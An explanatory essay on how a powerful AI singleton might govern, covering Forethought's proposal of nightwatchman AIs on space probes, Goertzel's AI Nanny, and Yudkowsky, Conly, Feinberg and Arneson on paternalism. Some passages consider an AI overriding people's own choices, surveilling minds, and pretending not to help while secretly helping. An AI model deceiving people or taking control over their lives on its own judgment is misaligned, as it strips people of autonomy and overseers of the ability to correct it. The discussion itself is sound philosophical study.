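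On Earth, a government can usually wait for a crime and then punish it, but across space that would take too long. If an aggressor conquered an inhabited galaxy, the nearest neighbours might need millions of years to find out and prepare a response. For comparison, Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that historical empires held together when messages took up to about three months. Each neighbour would also prefer to leave the response to someone else. So enforcement has to happen on the spot, before the crime.

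Forethought gives three reasons why it wouldn't be enough for each star to defend itself, even if defence is easier than attack. Settlers might burn up much of the available resources in a race to grab them. A reckless civilisation might destroy everyone else, for instance by triggering vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state that would spread at the speed of light and destroy all particles in its path. Damon Binder puts the chance that anyone could ever trigger it deliberately at about 25%. And a cruel civilisation might create astronomical suffering behind defences nobody could break through, which was also Yudkowsky's worry about torture polises.

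The number of colonies makes even a rare disaster likely. If each of N star systems independently has a probability p of going badly wrong, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is one in a billion and there are ten billion systems, the probability of at least one occurrence is more than 99.99%. Forethought considers billions of galaxies with millions of systems each, or at least 10^15 systems. The calculation doesn't apply to vacuum decay if physics makes it impossible, since p would then be zero everywhere.

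Under the proposal, no probe could leave the solar system without a nightwatchman on board, except perhaps a slow probe that couldn't copy itself. The nightwatchman would remain more powerful than anyone in the colony and would watch heavy industry and any new superintelligence. It would let further probes leave only if they carried copies of it. It would enforce the same code everywhere, requiring people to respect property rights and forbidding them to destroy the universe or create astronomical suffering. Otherwise the inhabitants could govern themselves however they wished, so the code does little to restrict ordinary cruelty inside a closed colony.

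People could also ask the nightwatchmen to enforce contracts. Suppose Earl, on Earth, agrees to run computers that produce pure pleasure, which Andy values, while Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, runs copies of Earl. Earl can't tell from a distance what Andy's computers are doing. If Andy cheats, Earl finds out two million years later, after keeping his own side of the bargain all that time. A nightwatchman at each end could check that both keep the agreement. Nozick's minimal state enforces contracts too. Forethought tentatively suggests that the nightwatchmen might also collect taxes for public goods, but Nozick would have objected, because he thought taxes on earnings were on a par with forced labour.

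Forethought discusses several drawbacks. The universal code could lock in a mistake. If it is too broad or too hard to change, it might prevent moral progress, and if it is too narrow or too easy to change, someone will find a way around it. Forethought would allow legitimate authorities to update it, perhaps by a vote of everyone, but doesn't say who should get a vote. Updates would also stop reaching the most distant colonies once the expansion of the universe carried them out of range.

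The nightwatchmen could also all share a bug, and since each would be stronger than everyone around it, that bug could ruin every colony. Designers could vary the nightwatchmen, but more designs would mean a greater chance that at least one was faulty. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, over all civilisations and the whole future, to be well below one. With 10^15 systems, each nightwatchman's chance of ever failing would have to be far below one in 10^15. Forethought concedes that perfect reliability is out of reach today but hopes that backups, error correction and mathematically verified software might make it possible.

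The last drawback is surveillance. Some people would feel less free or less private under a nightwatchman, which would make the future worth less to them. Forethought suggests matching the level of surveillance to the danger, so that a few people might get away with not paying their taxes but nobody could experiment with vacuum decay. The nightwatchmen might also switch themselves off once the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another. Most of the people who will ever live might be born after that and so live without the surveillance, but nobody could then stop a galaxy from creating astronomical suffering.

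Forethought wouldn't trust any present government with such powers. It supports the plan only because it thinks engineers will eventually be able to build AI systems that provably stick to a precise task. Forethought says it would probably oppose the nightwatchmen if nobody could guarantee that they would enforce only the narrow code. Its case therefore depends on whether such limits can hold, which is a separate question from whether they are the right ones.

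A reader of *A nightwatchman on every probe* suggested running smaller trials first. People could increase everyone's resources tenfold, see what went wrong, and repeat this several times within the solar system before anyone left it. The trials would reveal some failures while people could still correct them, but they couldn't reproduce the long delays that make the nightwatchmen necessary.

### What the nightwatchman would be guarding

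Forethought took the idea from a space governance supplement to *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In the scenario, which is a recommendation rather than a forecast, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The supplement suggests in one sentence that every probe might have to carry a nightwatchman to keep colonies from seizing resources that belong to others. This raises the question of how anyone came to own those resources.

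In the scenario's epilogue, people receive claims to parts of space and can sell them, and some rich people buy up other people's galaxies. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that a person with a thousand galaxies could live roughly a thousand times as long as a person with one, because lifespan ultimately depends on usable energy. It also compares the plan to the privatisation of Russian industry after the Soviet Union fell. Ordinary Russians received shares and sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled most of the wealth.

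The supplement considers a waiting period before people may sell, and admits that even this is somewhat paternalistic. The critic would ban the sales altogether, and argues that the law already forbids people to sell their organs or sell themselves into slavery. A nightwatchman that enforced this ban would be protecting competent adults from their own choices, which Nozick said a state may not do. The ban could also be defended as a way to protect others, on the grounds that very rich owners would use their wealth to take more from everyone else, and this argument fits a peacekeeper's role better. The critic also suggests handing out only the nearest regions now and leaving the rest for later generations to distribute, which avoids the conflict. The supplement describes a similar scheme that distributes 10% of the resources at once, 10% after a century and 10% after a millennium.

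All of this assumes that property rights will still hold. *On owning galaxies* argues that people who expect to exchange AI shares for galaxies lack imagination, and that it would be stranger for an AI to respect human property than to wipe humans out. A loyal nightwatchman would by definition enforce the code it was given, so the objection is mainly to the assumption that anyone will be able to build one.

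The scenario also forbids slavery and torture, though the supplement acknowledges that only an advanced superintelligence may be able to work out exactly what those words cover. In a discussion of *AI 2040* on the Alignment Forum, one commenter worried about believers who tell their AI assistants to keep them faithful to their religion for ever. The commenter argued that someone is bound to try this and that others will copy them to prove their devotion. Such a believer harms nobody else and has consented, so a strict peacekeeper would have to allow it. Another participant suggested a general rule against permanent commitments by people who don't know what they are giving up. The rule would also apply to the man who wants permanent bliss, and it would let him proceed once he understood what he was giving up.

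### A nanny with an end date

Ben Goertzel had proposed a temporary guardian more than a decade earlier. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), he wondered whether some form of "AI Nanny" might be the best way to reach a Singularity that reflected human values. The Singularity is the point at which AI far surpasses human intelligence. He developed the idea in the 2012 paper *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*. The Nanny would be only mildly superhuman, with worldwide surveillance powers, and would delay the Singularity until people understood how to make it go well, or possibly for ever.

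Like the 2025 night watchman, the Nanny would suppress any technology that could get in its way and would reconsider its understanding of its goals if humans asked it to. But the 2025 night watchman would keep improving itself so that other AIs could improve too, whereas the Nanny exists to slow that process down. As TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg describe it in *Nanny AI*, the Nanny would also nurture humanity as well as protect it, and its goals would draw on what people would want on further reflection. This could give it reasons to intervene in their lives that a night watchman would not have.

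Goertzel's plan also has a firmer ending, because the Nanny would hand control to another AI at a time fixed in advance. The 2025 night watchman retires only if the major powers agree, and one of them might prefer to keep it. A fixed date removes that veto, but it could arrive before anyone had built a trustworthy successor.

Goertzel thought the Nanny might be a necessary evil, and he acknowledged that it had its own risks. *Nanny AI* reports a more basic objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who argued that building a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of building a friendly superintelligence. If they are right, the Nanny can't buy time to solve those problems, because nobody could safely build it until they had solved them. The 2025 proposal avoids this objection by assuming that researchers have already solved alignment. But one commenter asked whether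 people who could build an AI that reliably did what they intended might do better to have it promote human flourishing directly.

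## The case for protecting people from their own choices

A night watchman would stop an invasion but stand by while a man destroyed his own mind, which many people would call neglect. The case for a singleton that does more rests on four claims: that a ruler with enough power is responsible for what it allows, that it could restrain one person without restricting anyone else, that future technology will make some mistakes permanent, and that people are bad at getting what they want. Yudkowsky, who proposed the Sysop in 2001, argued for the first three in 2008. The philosopher Sarah Conly later argued for the fourth, though she was writing about ordinary governments.

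### Doing nothing is also a choice

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated online whether a single AI might suddenly outstrip everyone else. Yudkowsky complained that Hanson was accusing him of trying to take over the world, and replied with an essay called "Not Taking Over the World", reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He asked what Hanson could do, if someone granted him unlimited power, that wouldn't amount to taking over the world.

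Yudkowsky objected to a superintelligence doing nothing by citing an old argument, which he credited to Epicurus, that a god who could prevent evil but won't is malevolent. Someone who could cure every disease but doesn't has decided that the sick will stay sick. A ruler with unlimited power can't say that it wanted to help but couldn't, as a weak ruler can, or that it had to restrain people to survive, as a threatened ruler can. Yudkowsky wrote that "the only excuse for not helping is if you shouldn't", and he thought that was harder to establish.

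He qualified the argument in several ways. Someone who doesn't trust himself not to destroy the world is right to leave the power alone. Murderers remain responsible for their murders even if someone else could have stopped them. And it would stretch the meaning of "taking over the world" to apply it to someone who left the world as it was. So the argument shows that a singleton needs a reason to let a man harm himself, not that letting him do so is as bad as harming him. The man's choice might be a good enough reason.

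### Fred and his electric shocks

Human laws have to be general. Yudkowsky gave the example of Fred the Deranged, who spends all day giving himself electric shocks. To stop him, a government would have to pass a law that also caught harmless people, or let officials decide case by case, a power they might abuse. Many people would therefore tolerate Fred's shocks to protect everyone's liberty. Yudkowsky argued that a ruler with unlimited power couldn't use this defence, because it could override Fred's rights while protecting everyone else's.

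The example is a little unfair, because even a soft paternalist would step in if Fred were deranged. If he is sane and simply likes the shocks, the singleton's precision would let it stop him without side effects, but it would still need a reason to do so.

A real singleton would not have unlimited precision either. One reader pointed out that an AI with advanced nanotechnology would still have to obey physics, and that every bit of extra control would make it more invasive. To pick out Fred, the singleton has to know what Fred and everybody else do at home. It would be looking for bad habits as well as the weapons a night watchman would look for.

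### Mistakes that nobody can undo

In John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age* (2002), a young man named Phaethon is about to come of age and gain command of his family's Sophotech, one of the superintelligent machines that serve his society. His father, Helion, warns him that others will let him destroy himself, because their society's first law is that no peaceful activity is forbidden. Phaethon replies that he can't be free to make his own successes without also being free to make his own mistakes. Helion thinks "mistake" is too simple a word, because in one rash moment an adult can delete his own memory, judgement or free will, and everyone else has to stand by "with folded hands", since nobody may force a cure on him.

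Yudkowsky discussed this scene in another essay in 2008. It bothered him because he had once favoured something very like Wright's society. He now suspected he had believed in it partly because it was easy to defend. He hadn't been very afraid of superintelligent paternalism himself, but he had been afraid of what people would say if he supported it. He compared the wish for control to an acquaintance's habit of driving across the country because flying scared him. The man felt safer with his own hands on the wheel, though flying was statistically safer.

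Long lives make the problem worse. Suppose a man has a one in a thousand chance each year of an hour so bad that he would wreck his mind if he could. Over 80 years, the chance of at least one such hour is about 8%. Over a thousand years it is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

Today, a person who survives such an hour can often recover from it, but a man who has deleted his judgement can't restore it himself, and in Wright's society nobody else is allowed to restore it for him.

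This is a good argument against letting people alter their minds instantly, but preventing that doesn't require a full-time guardian. One reader suggested making people spend ten hours on such a decision without wavering. Another recalled that Windows XP undoes a change of screen resolution after a few seconds unless the user confirms it, in case the user can no longer see the screen. The Windows method would not work for every edit, since a man who had just made himself want nothing but bliss would presumably confirm the change. The ten-hour wait would prevent most rash edits, but to stop someone who had wanted permanent bliss for years, the singleton would have to be a hard paternalist.

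### Forbidding a power, withholding it, and letting people sell it

Yudkowsky thought a mind that kept growing more intelligent would eventually be able to edit itself. To prevent this, a singleton would have to protect people from their own abilities, by monitoring their minds or steering their growth away from the obvious course. He did not conclude that it should forbid people to alter their minds.

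A much milder policy is to withhold powers that people haven't yet grown into. Yudkowsky compared this to gravity. People don't have the option of simply floating out of the atmosphere to die, yet nobody calls gravity a tyrant, and those who study hard enough can still build a spaceship. (His *Free to Optimize* discusses improving the world's general rules.) He placed both permitting and banning a market in dangerous powers somewhere between these cases. The buyer hasn't grown into the power, but the singleton isn't the one offering it.

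Yudkowsky hoped that by the time people could do their own neurosurgery, they would be wise enough not to ruin themselves with it. He thought people should get less help with more dangerous acts. They would have to build their own tools for some, and do their own science for the most dangerous. He suggested that a singleton might be justified in banning standard textbooks in certain fields, which would also leave people the joy of making major discoveries themselves.

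His readers found problems with this. Hanson doubted that being able to recreate a power from scratch was a strong sign that someone would use it well. A brilliant neuroscientist, for example, can be suicidal. Another reader noted that it is easier to learn how to make a change than how to fix one that has gone wrong. A third said that without textbooks nobody could learn from other people's mistakes. Yudkowsky conceded that this was a fair comment, explaining that he was used to AI research, where people who don't know what they are doing usually fail to build anything and so don't get hurt.

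The textbook ban also goes well beyond withholding, because it stops a willing author from teaching a willing reader. A singleton would have no authority to do that under the interaction-only rule.

### People who fail at their own aims

In *Against Autonomy*, Conly (2013) argues that governments should forbid some choices because people make them so badly. She would ban cigarettes and trans fats, make restaurants serve smaller portions, limit personal debt, and require people to save more. She starts with a man about to drink antifreeze because he thinks it is a sports drink. If he refused to believe her warning, she would grab his arm. She thinks many everyday choices are essentially the same, except that the error is often in people's reasoning, so more information doesn't correct it. Despite decades of health warnings and high prices, about 20% of American adults still smoked when she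 wrote, and she thought most of them probably wished they didn't.

Conly wants to help people reach their own goals, and she rejects the view that some ways of living are better for people regardless of what they want. She thinks a restriction is justified if it does more good than harm, counting how much people hate it as part of the harm. She would presumably stop a man from choosing permanent bliss if he had misjudged what it would be like. But if it really was what he wanted most, her argument gives the singleton no reason to stop him.

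A mistake about means can be hard to tell from an unusual goal. A smoker may want to be healthy and also enjoy smoking. Conly argues that because people reason so badly, his smoking doesn't prove he cares more about cigarettes than his health. But a critic of her book objected that a ban might impose someone else's weighting of the smoker's own values. A superintelligence might be able to work out how he would weigh them after careful thought, if there is a definite answer.

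Conly's argument would justify much more interference by a superintelligence than by a government. She opposes arranging people's marriages or forbidding them careers they seem unsuited to, partly because nobody can predict well enough how these choices will turn out. A film studio wrote that Fred Astaire couldn't sing or act, and J. K. Rowling received twelve rejection slips. A superintelligence might make far better predictions. Her other reason would still apply, because people lose a great deal when they are kept from the person they want to marry or the job they dream of.

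She also insists that paternalistic governments should be democratic. One of her reasons is that everyone shares the same weaknesses in reasoning, so those weaknesses give no group a claim to rule the rest. A superintelligence might not share them, which would make it a better guardian by her standards but would also remove that reason for democratic control.

### Objections that assume a bad guardian

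Many objections to paternalism are about the people who would carry it out. Mill objects that outsiders know too little about the person they want to help, and More objects that power corrupts. Another objection is that officials don't suffer from their own mistakes. A superintelligence that understood people well and had no desire for power would avoid much of this criticism.

The laws are also blunt. Richard Arneson, a philosopher who defends hard paternalism, notes in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that laws have to be coarse-grained if anyone is to administer them. For example, a law that makes everyone who enters the woods in hunting season wear bright red burdens careful walkers as well as reckless ones. A superintelligence could stop only the walker who was about to step into the line of fire and leave the others alone.

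A singleton could protect people from their own choices without punishing them. Conly admits that it seems cruel to penalise people who have already hurt themselves, so she would rather stop companies from making cigarettes than punish smokers. A singleton could go further and make the harmful act impossible, as the Sysop would with attacks on other people. Conly is also less worried than most about privacy, because she thinks people mainly fear that someone will use information against them. But a guardian that tailored its help to each person would intrude on privacy more than a government that banned cigarettes, because it would need to know far more about them.

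These objections therefore weaken if the guardian is wise and precise, but people still have to be able to tell that it is, because a badly designed guardian could also claim to know better than they do. Yudkowsky asked whether people would be wise to second-guess a superintelligence's view of who should decide, if it were kind enough to care about humans. Hanson objected that if the answer to every disagreement is that the AI is smarter and more moral than you, there is no point in discussing what it should do. He added that if its designers instead test it against their own moral intuitions, everyone else has reason to worry about those intuitions.

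### A right that doesn't depend on choosing well

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg gives the best-known defence of a right to harm oneself. In *Harm to Self* (1986), he writes that a person's life "belongs to him and to no one else", and that he must therefore be the one to decide what to do with it when nobody else's interests are directly involved. Feinberg compares this right to a nation's sovereignty over its territory. *Feinberg's Anti-Paternalism and the Balancing Strategy* (2005) explains that, on his view, the right holds however large the self-harm is and however little coercion would prevent it. On this view, being wiser does not entitle a guardian to intervene, just as having better economists does not entitle a country to take over its neighbour's finance ministry.

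But Feinberg protects only choices that are voluntary enough, and the standard rises with the size and permanence of the harm. A choice may fall short because someone made it under threat, in a panic, without much thought, or because of a factual mistake or bad reasoning. A choice to alter one's brain permanently would have to meet a very high standard, and a superintelligence would be extremely good at finding mistakes, so it could restrain a great many people without violating Feinberg's principle. It would still have to allow any choice it found nothing wrong with.

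Arneson thinks Feinberg's view gives the wrong answer in some cases. He imagines Tom, a young man who wants to kill himself over a disappointment, perhaps because someone else adopted the rabbit he wanted. Tom isn't ill or misinformed, and he knows he would get over it but doesn't care. On Feinberg's view, it would be wrong to stop him by law. Arneson calls it fanaticism to insist on any right when infringing it slightly would do someone an enormous amount of good.

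Arneson's view of Tom is hard to dispute, but Tom's case is easy for the paternalist because a guardian might have to hold him for only a week before he was glad to be alive. The man who wants permanent bliss might still want it after fifty years, in which case the guardian would have to restrain him the whole time. Someone could reasonably stop Tom and still think the other man has a right to his edit.

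One reader of "Not Taking Over the World" tried to say what people lose when someone else makes the right choice for them. Compare a woman who finds the perfect house and moves in with a woman whom a well-meaning authority forces to move into the same house. Then suppose that an AI could either give humanity its ideal future now or help people decide on it for themselves, which would take three weeks longer. With 7 billion people living 70 years each on average, the number who would die in those three weeks is about

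7 billion × 3 / (70 × 52) ≈ 6 million.

The reader thought that one person's wish to choose obviously couldn't justify this, but that the wishes of billions might count for more. If the risk is spread evenly, the delay gives each person roughly a one in 1,200 chance of dying before the decision. Some people would accept that risk to have a say in the future, but the delay would also impose it on people who wouldn't.

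### Equal standing

*Against Paternalism*, a libertarian reply to Conly, objects that respecting people requires taking their rights and autonomy seriously as well as caring about their welfare.

Conly answers that it isn't disrespectful to estimate someone's abilities accurately. Such an estimate can sound presumptuous from another human, who has the same weaknesses, but a superintelligence's estimate might be correct.

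A superintelligence that restricted only people who choose badly would treat people unequally. Two neighbours could have different freedoms because it had judged one of them less competent. A general ban avoids ranking people, but it restricts many who don't need it.

Arneson thinks fairness favours the paternalist. Some people are born with good judgement or learn it from their families, and others aren't so lucky. Leaving everyone free benefits the first group at the expense of the second, so he calls antipaternalism "an ideology of the good choosers". This is a serious argument if welfare is all that matters. It is less convincing to someone who would rather make poor choices than have a lower standing than their neighbours. It also doesn't address domination, the worry that people are unfree under a power that could interfere at will, even if it never does.

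### What would be left to do?

Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947) raises a different worry. Its humanoid robots, built to serve and obey people and guard them from harm, spread from planet to planet and take control of human life in order to make people happy. According to Kirkus Reviews' notice of *The Humanoids*, a volume that includes the story, they forbid anything dangerous, exciting or new. Their inventor, Sledge, tries to destroy them with the help of Underhill, a man who sells robots, but fails. The humanoids operate on Sledge, who comes back with no memory of his earlier life and announces that he is happy. Underhill ends up sitting with folded hands because there is nothing left for him to do.

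The humanoids are poor guardians in one respect, since they care about little besides safety and contentment. A wiser guardian would let people climb mountains. Even Arneson agrees that a life of being ordered about isn't a good one. Conly argues that sensible restrictions leave people freer to concentrate on what matters to them, because few people want to spend their time studying food additives. Feinberg warned in 1971 that adults treated as children would become like children. Conly replies, following Aristotle, that people get better at making good decisions by making them, even with guidance.

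That reply works better for guidance than for bans, because bans leave people no decision to practise on. Even a wise guardian could take away too much of a person's achievement. Suppose a woman sails across an ocean alone, and the guardian will rescue her only if she is about to drown. She has still achieved something, just as a climber with a rope has. If the guardian also corrects her course whenever she makes a mistake, it has done much of the sailing. People who value achievement therefore need a guardian that lets them fail, though it might still save their lives.

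Sledge's operation raises another problem, because a powerful enough guardian can make people approve of what it does. A reader of "Not Taking Over the World" suggested that a ruler could avoid being hated by making everyone happy by design. Another replied that nobody would complain if the ruler blew up the Earth either, and that a better test was what people would say if told the plan beforehand. Sledge would have refused the operation. By the same test, the guardian should let the man have his permanent bliss, because he asked for it while he could still want other things.

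### Agreeing in advance to be restrained

People could also choose how much protection they want. In the novel *The Golden Age*, anyone may sign a Werewolf Contract, which authorises someone else to use force to keep the signer away from addictions, bad dreams and harmful changes to the mind. James Miller pointed out in reply to Yudkowsky that one moment of weakness is not enough to ruin someone who has signed. Hanson agreed that a single decision could protect someone against every later lapse. Even a superintelligence that only polices how people treat one another could enforce such contracts. Feinberg's principle also allows them, because it lets people bind their future selves.

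Yudkowsky asked what gives a person's past self the right to coerce the future one. He asked whether someone could sign a contract letting the Church convert him back if he ever stopped being a Christian, or agree to have his mind overwritten with an approximation of Richard Dawkins, which would then be tortured forever. Anyone who wouldn't enforce these contracts already has a view about which states of mind are bad, and Yudkowsky expected someone to ask next why the law shouldn't forbid those states directly. He also noted that Phaethon refuses to sign because of pride, and thought that many people are at least that foolish and that it would be cruel to let them suffer horribly for it.

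Miller answered that his present self does know better than some of his future selves in their worst hours. He couldn't list every dangerous situation in advance, so it made sense to appoint a guardian who could judge when the time came. He compared this to accepting the terms of a download without reading every word, which people can do because no court would enforce a clause that gave Microsoft all their wealth. He conceded that if most people alive today moved into Wright's world, he would want the Sophotechs to be somewhat paternalistic.

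It also matters whether the signer can cancel. If he can do so at once, he may cancel in the hour the contract was meant for, but if he can never cancel, he may be stuck with it after he has sincerely changed his mind. Wright's novel illustrates the second danger with Orpheus, the richest man in history, who has altered his brain so that his values never change and has lost touch with the age he lives in.

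A singleton could deal with part of this by enforcing only contracts that the signer periodically renews when calm. A gambler who asks a friend to lock him in for the night is usually grateful both before and after. A man who has left the Church and stayed out for years would let his contract expire. The singleton wouldn't need a list of bad states of mind, but it would need some standard for when a person is calm. The method also works only for temporary lapses. Trials of commitment contracts offer some evidence on how many people would sign.

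None of this protects people like Phaethon, who won't sign. One later reader proposed giving everyone some protection by default and letting them remove it. If removing it required a long waiting period, Phaethon could still give up his protection out of pride, but only if his pride lasted the whole period.

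## Changing the rules of the world, and letting humanity decide which rules

A guardian that corrects people's mistakes one by one takes away some of their control over their lives, even when it is right. A night watchman preserves that control but lets people age and die. Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* (2009) describes a middle course, in which a superintelligence improves the general rules of the world and lets people make their own lives within them. Yudkowsky liked this idea, but he didn't think programmers should be the ones to build it into an AI. He wanted the AI to work out what humanity would choose if people knew more and had thought longer, and to act on that.

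### What predictable rules are for

Yudkowsky came to the idea through law. Courts in many countries follow the decisions of earlier courts, a principle called stare decisis. During his Orthodox Jewish education, he had resented the idea that medieval rabbis would always be wiser than modern ones, and he took stare decisis for more of the same. Engineers, after all, don't have to copy old designs. Then he learned that the usual reason for following precedent is that people can sign contracts and make plans only if they know how a court will rule. If that is right, judges should worry less about getting the best result in each case and more about giving people a stable setting where they can look after themselves.

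One reader replied that the economist Friedrich Hayek had already said this. Another complained that a consistent court keeps repeating its mistakes, while an inconsistent one can correct them. The complaint would apply to a superintelligence too, since stable rules are only worth having if they are fairly good to begin with.

Yudkowsky also worried about help that is too strong. When a woman helps her brother, she doesn't know enough about his life to arrange all of it, so plenty still depends on what he does. A superintelligence might leave him nothing to do. *Free to Optimize* distinguishes two ways this could hurt him. If he is sure that help will come, he may stop trying, like some children who grow up with hundred-million-dollar trust funds. And if the help is thorough enough, trying may make no difference.

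An AI could try to preserve people's motivation by pretending that it won't help and then helping anyway. Yudkowsky remarked that this trick hadn't worked well for the US central bankers Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, though a superintelligence might lie more convincingly. But he thought people want to steer their own lives, not just believe that they do. The philosopher Toby Ord asked whether he meant that two people in the same brain state could be having different amounts of fun. Yudkowsky said he did, in the sense of "fun" that mattered to him, because a man in love has reason to care whether the woman he loves is a person or an unconscious puppet. Someone who would happily plug into Nozick's experience machine will disagree, and for that person an illusion of control would do just as well.

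### The $250 gift

Suppose an AI predicts that you will earn $999,750. It wants you to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives you $250 and leaves. You seem to have made 99.975% of the money yourself. But if the AI had predicted that you would do nothing, it would have given you the whole million. Writing e for your earnings, and assuming that the AI predicts them correctly, you end up with

max(e, 1,000,000).

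Unless you can earn more than a million by yourself, your work has no effect on how rich you are.

Now suppose another AI gives you a flat $1,000,000 whatever you earn. You end up with

1,000,000 + e,

which comes to $1,999,750. This AI gives you four thousand times as much, and yet it interferes less, because every dollar you earn still makes you a dollar richer.

The AI with the $250 has left, and if you now stop working, you will have only $250, so it may seem to control nothing. But an AI that predicts people well enough would have foreseen that you would stop and given you the million. Yudkowsky compares the case to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects you to take just that box and leave behind a smaller sum next to it. People who leave the smaller sum reason that the predictor will have foreseen whatever they choose. If they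 are right, choosing to be idle would have brought you the million; otherwise, the $250 is only a small present.

An AI might also give you $1,000,000 because it wants you to end up with exactly $1,999,750. You would receive the same sum as from the flat gift, but nothing you did would make any difference. Your final wealth under each policy would be:

| Your earnings | AI tops you up to $1,000,000 | AI gives a flat $1,000,000 | AI aims for exactly $1,999,750 |
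|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $1,999,750 |
| $1,500,000 | $1,500,000 | $2,500,000 | $1,999,750 |

Yudkowsky raised an objection to his own example. If you welcome a million dollars from one AI and resent the same million from another, you care about how the AI reached its decision, which seems a lot to ask of anyone trying to help. He answered that whether the method matters depends on the person's goal. Someone who wants a cure for cancer shouldn't mind who finds it or how. But if she wants to make a fortune by her own efforts, an AI that wants to help her has to respect that.

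A reader gave a simpler answer, that you need only care about what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less, not about its reasoning. This seems right, since the flat gift and the exact target give the same result only if you earn $999,750. But if you did earn that much, you couldn't tell from the money alone which policy the AI was following. An AI that wanted people to know that their work counted would have to announce its rule in advance and keep to it.

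Governments face a similar choice when they help the poor. One reader preferred fixed payments over having an official decide, case by case, how much each person deserved and whether the money would only encourage laziness. Another suggested an unconditional income for everyone, which works like the flat gift. A benefit that raises people's income to a set minimum works like the $250, because anyone below the minimum loses a dollar of benefit for every dollar they earn.

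Another reader suggested that people evolved to dislike being managed because most of the powerful planners our ancestors met were selfish, and those who didn't resist them ended up as slave labour. If so, the dislike may be a defence against exploiters that misfires when the planner is kind. But an evolutionary origin doesn't make the dislike a mistake. Evolution also gave people their love for their children, and few parents would give that up on learning where it came from.

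### Better laws of nature

In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky suggested that the AI could give people "a world that works on improved rules" and otherwise leave them alone. He reasoned that people would certainly pray to a superintelligence that answered, whereas they know gravity makes no exceptions, so they learn how it works and build wings. He couldn't think of any kind of help that would be less harmful to human beings, though he offered it only as a minimum that any better idea would have to match.

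Yudkowsky had sketched something similar in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, where he explained that he meant rules like the laws of nature, not regulations. One of the present rules is that people grow weaker and sicker with age, lose neurons and die, and he would have preferred the opposite. He wanted the rules to be few enough for people to learn them all in a reasonable time, and clear enough to predict and use.

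A woman who wants to swim to an island knows what she is risking if nobody can drown, but if an AI rescues swimmers only when it thinks best, she has to guess whether it will rescue her. One reader made the related point that a judge whose decision will bind later courts has a reason to look for a good rule instead of just favouring the more likeable party. For example, a good person who drives carelessly into someone loathsome who was driving carefully should pay. An AI that cared about everyone would constantly be tempted to make exceptions.

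But a background rule can restrict people as much as a ban. If the AI made it physically impossible to edit a brain, the man who wants permanent bliss would be as unable to get it as if the AI had forbidden it. So this position is only as moderate as the rules the AI chooses, and Yudkowsky didn't list them in *Free to Optimize*. One reader's short list was to end accidental death, unwanted suffering, illness, asteroid strikes and the like, and leave people to have fun.

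Another reader pointed out that humans can despair, and wanted to be able to drop out of the game now and then and rest somewhere easier. This reader asked for "fundamental choices" rather than choices within a scheme the AI had designed, where people could do as they liked under the rules but would not have chosen them.

### Could people understand the rules?

Most of the improvements people want concern complicated things like death and suffering, which are much harder to define than mass or charge. A reader of *Free to Optimize* therefore worried that applying the new rules might require intelligence. People would then live in a world run by an alien mind, perhaps a friendly one, whose behaviour they couldn't predict. The reader thought it might be better for the AI to seem like a person, because humans are good at reasoning about people.

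Yudkowsky replied that what is simple for humans differs from what is mathematically simple. A judge's reasoning is far more complicated than Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, but people find judges easier to predict because judges think much as they do. They would find a god cleverer than themselves harder to predict. When the reader still worried about rules that came from an alien mind, Yudkowsky answered that only the rules have to be understandable, not the process that produced them. An AI that understood humans could presumably work out which rules they would understand.

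This addresses the strangeness of the AI, but hard cases remain. One reader, thinking of legal drafting, argued that a law can't be both unambiguous and easy for ordinary people to read. In the same argument about taxes, one person claimed that a good tax code would take about a page, and another asked how it would define income. Yudkowsky wanted a constitutional limit on the total length of the law, so that one person could read all of it in a month while sleeping eight hours a night.

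A law of nature against unwanted suffering would have a similar problem. A marathon runner at the twentieth mile may want very much to stop but also want to finish, and somebody would have to decide whether her pain was unwanted. If the AI decides, it is judging individual cases again. A rule that stopped bodies from ageing would mostly avoid this problem, because it wouldn't depend on what anyone wanted at a given moment.

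### Does whoever picks the rules also pick the outcome?

A superintelligence might predict what everyone would do under each possible set of rules, then pick the set that led to the outcome it liked best. People would make their own choices, but the AI would have decided the outcome in advance, as it does when it aims for exactly $1,999,750. The forum discussion *Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?* (2022) opens with the suspicion that any human control would be an illusion, because the AI would understand people well enough to bring about whatever it wanted.

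One participant recommended *Free to Optimize* as part of the answer. Another thought the answer depended on how much slack the AI had in its preferences. An AI with none would arrange for a man to sip his water at 10:04:22 instead of 10:04:25 if that was a billionth of a percent better. An AI with some slack might know exactly what he was going to decide and still not intervene. A third suggestion was that the AI could deliberately limit its ability to predict people, out of respect for those who hate to feel that their choices are predetermined.

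Slack seems the better solution. An AI that gave you a flat million dollars could know exactly what you were going to earn without harming you, because the sum wouldn't depend on your earnings. It could likewise choose the rules for their general effects, such as whether people die young, rather than for what happens to any particular person. But people would have a hard time checking that it had done so.

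### Why Yudkowsky wouldn't build this into an AI

In *What I Think, If Not Why*, written in December 2008, Yudkowsky called himself strongly individualistic. His most painful memories were of people who thought they knew better and tried to do things on his behalf. The superintelligence he pictured would set up better rules, become as silent as the laws of nature, and vanish once nobody needed it. But he didn't think programmers should impose libertarianism, socialism or happiness on everyone, and he considered himself equally "barred from programming" his own preference into an AI, because it was only the idea of one human mind.

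Yudkowsky explains his reasoning most clearly in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, where he imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are clever enough to build a superintelligence and cautious enough to worry about getting it wrong. They ask what advice they would give to an atheist American Jew who was building one. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, so they would do better to tell him not to trust his present opinions and to give the whole world a say. Yudkowsky would give the programmers the same advice, so he thought he should take it himself.

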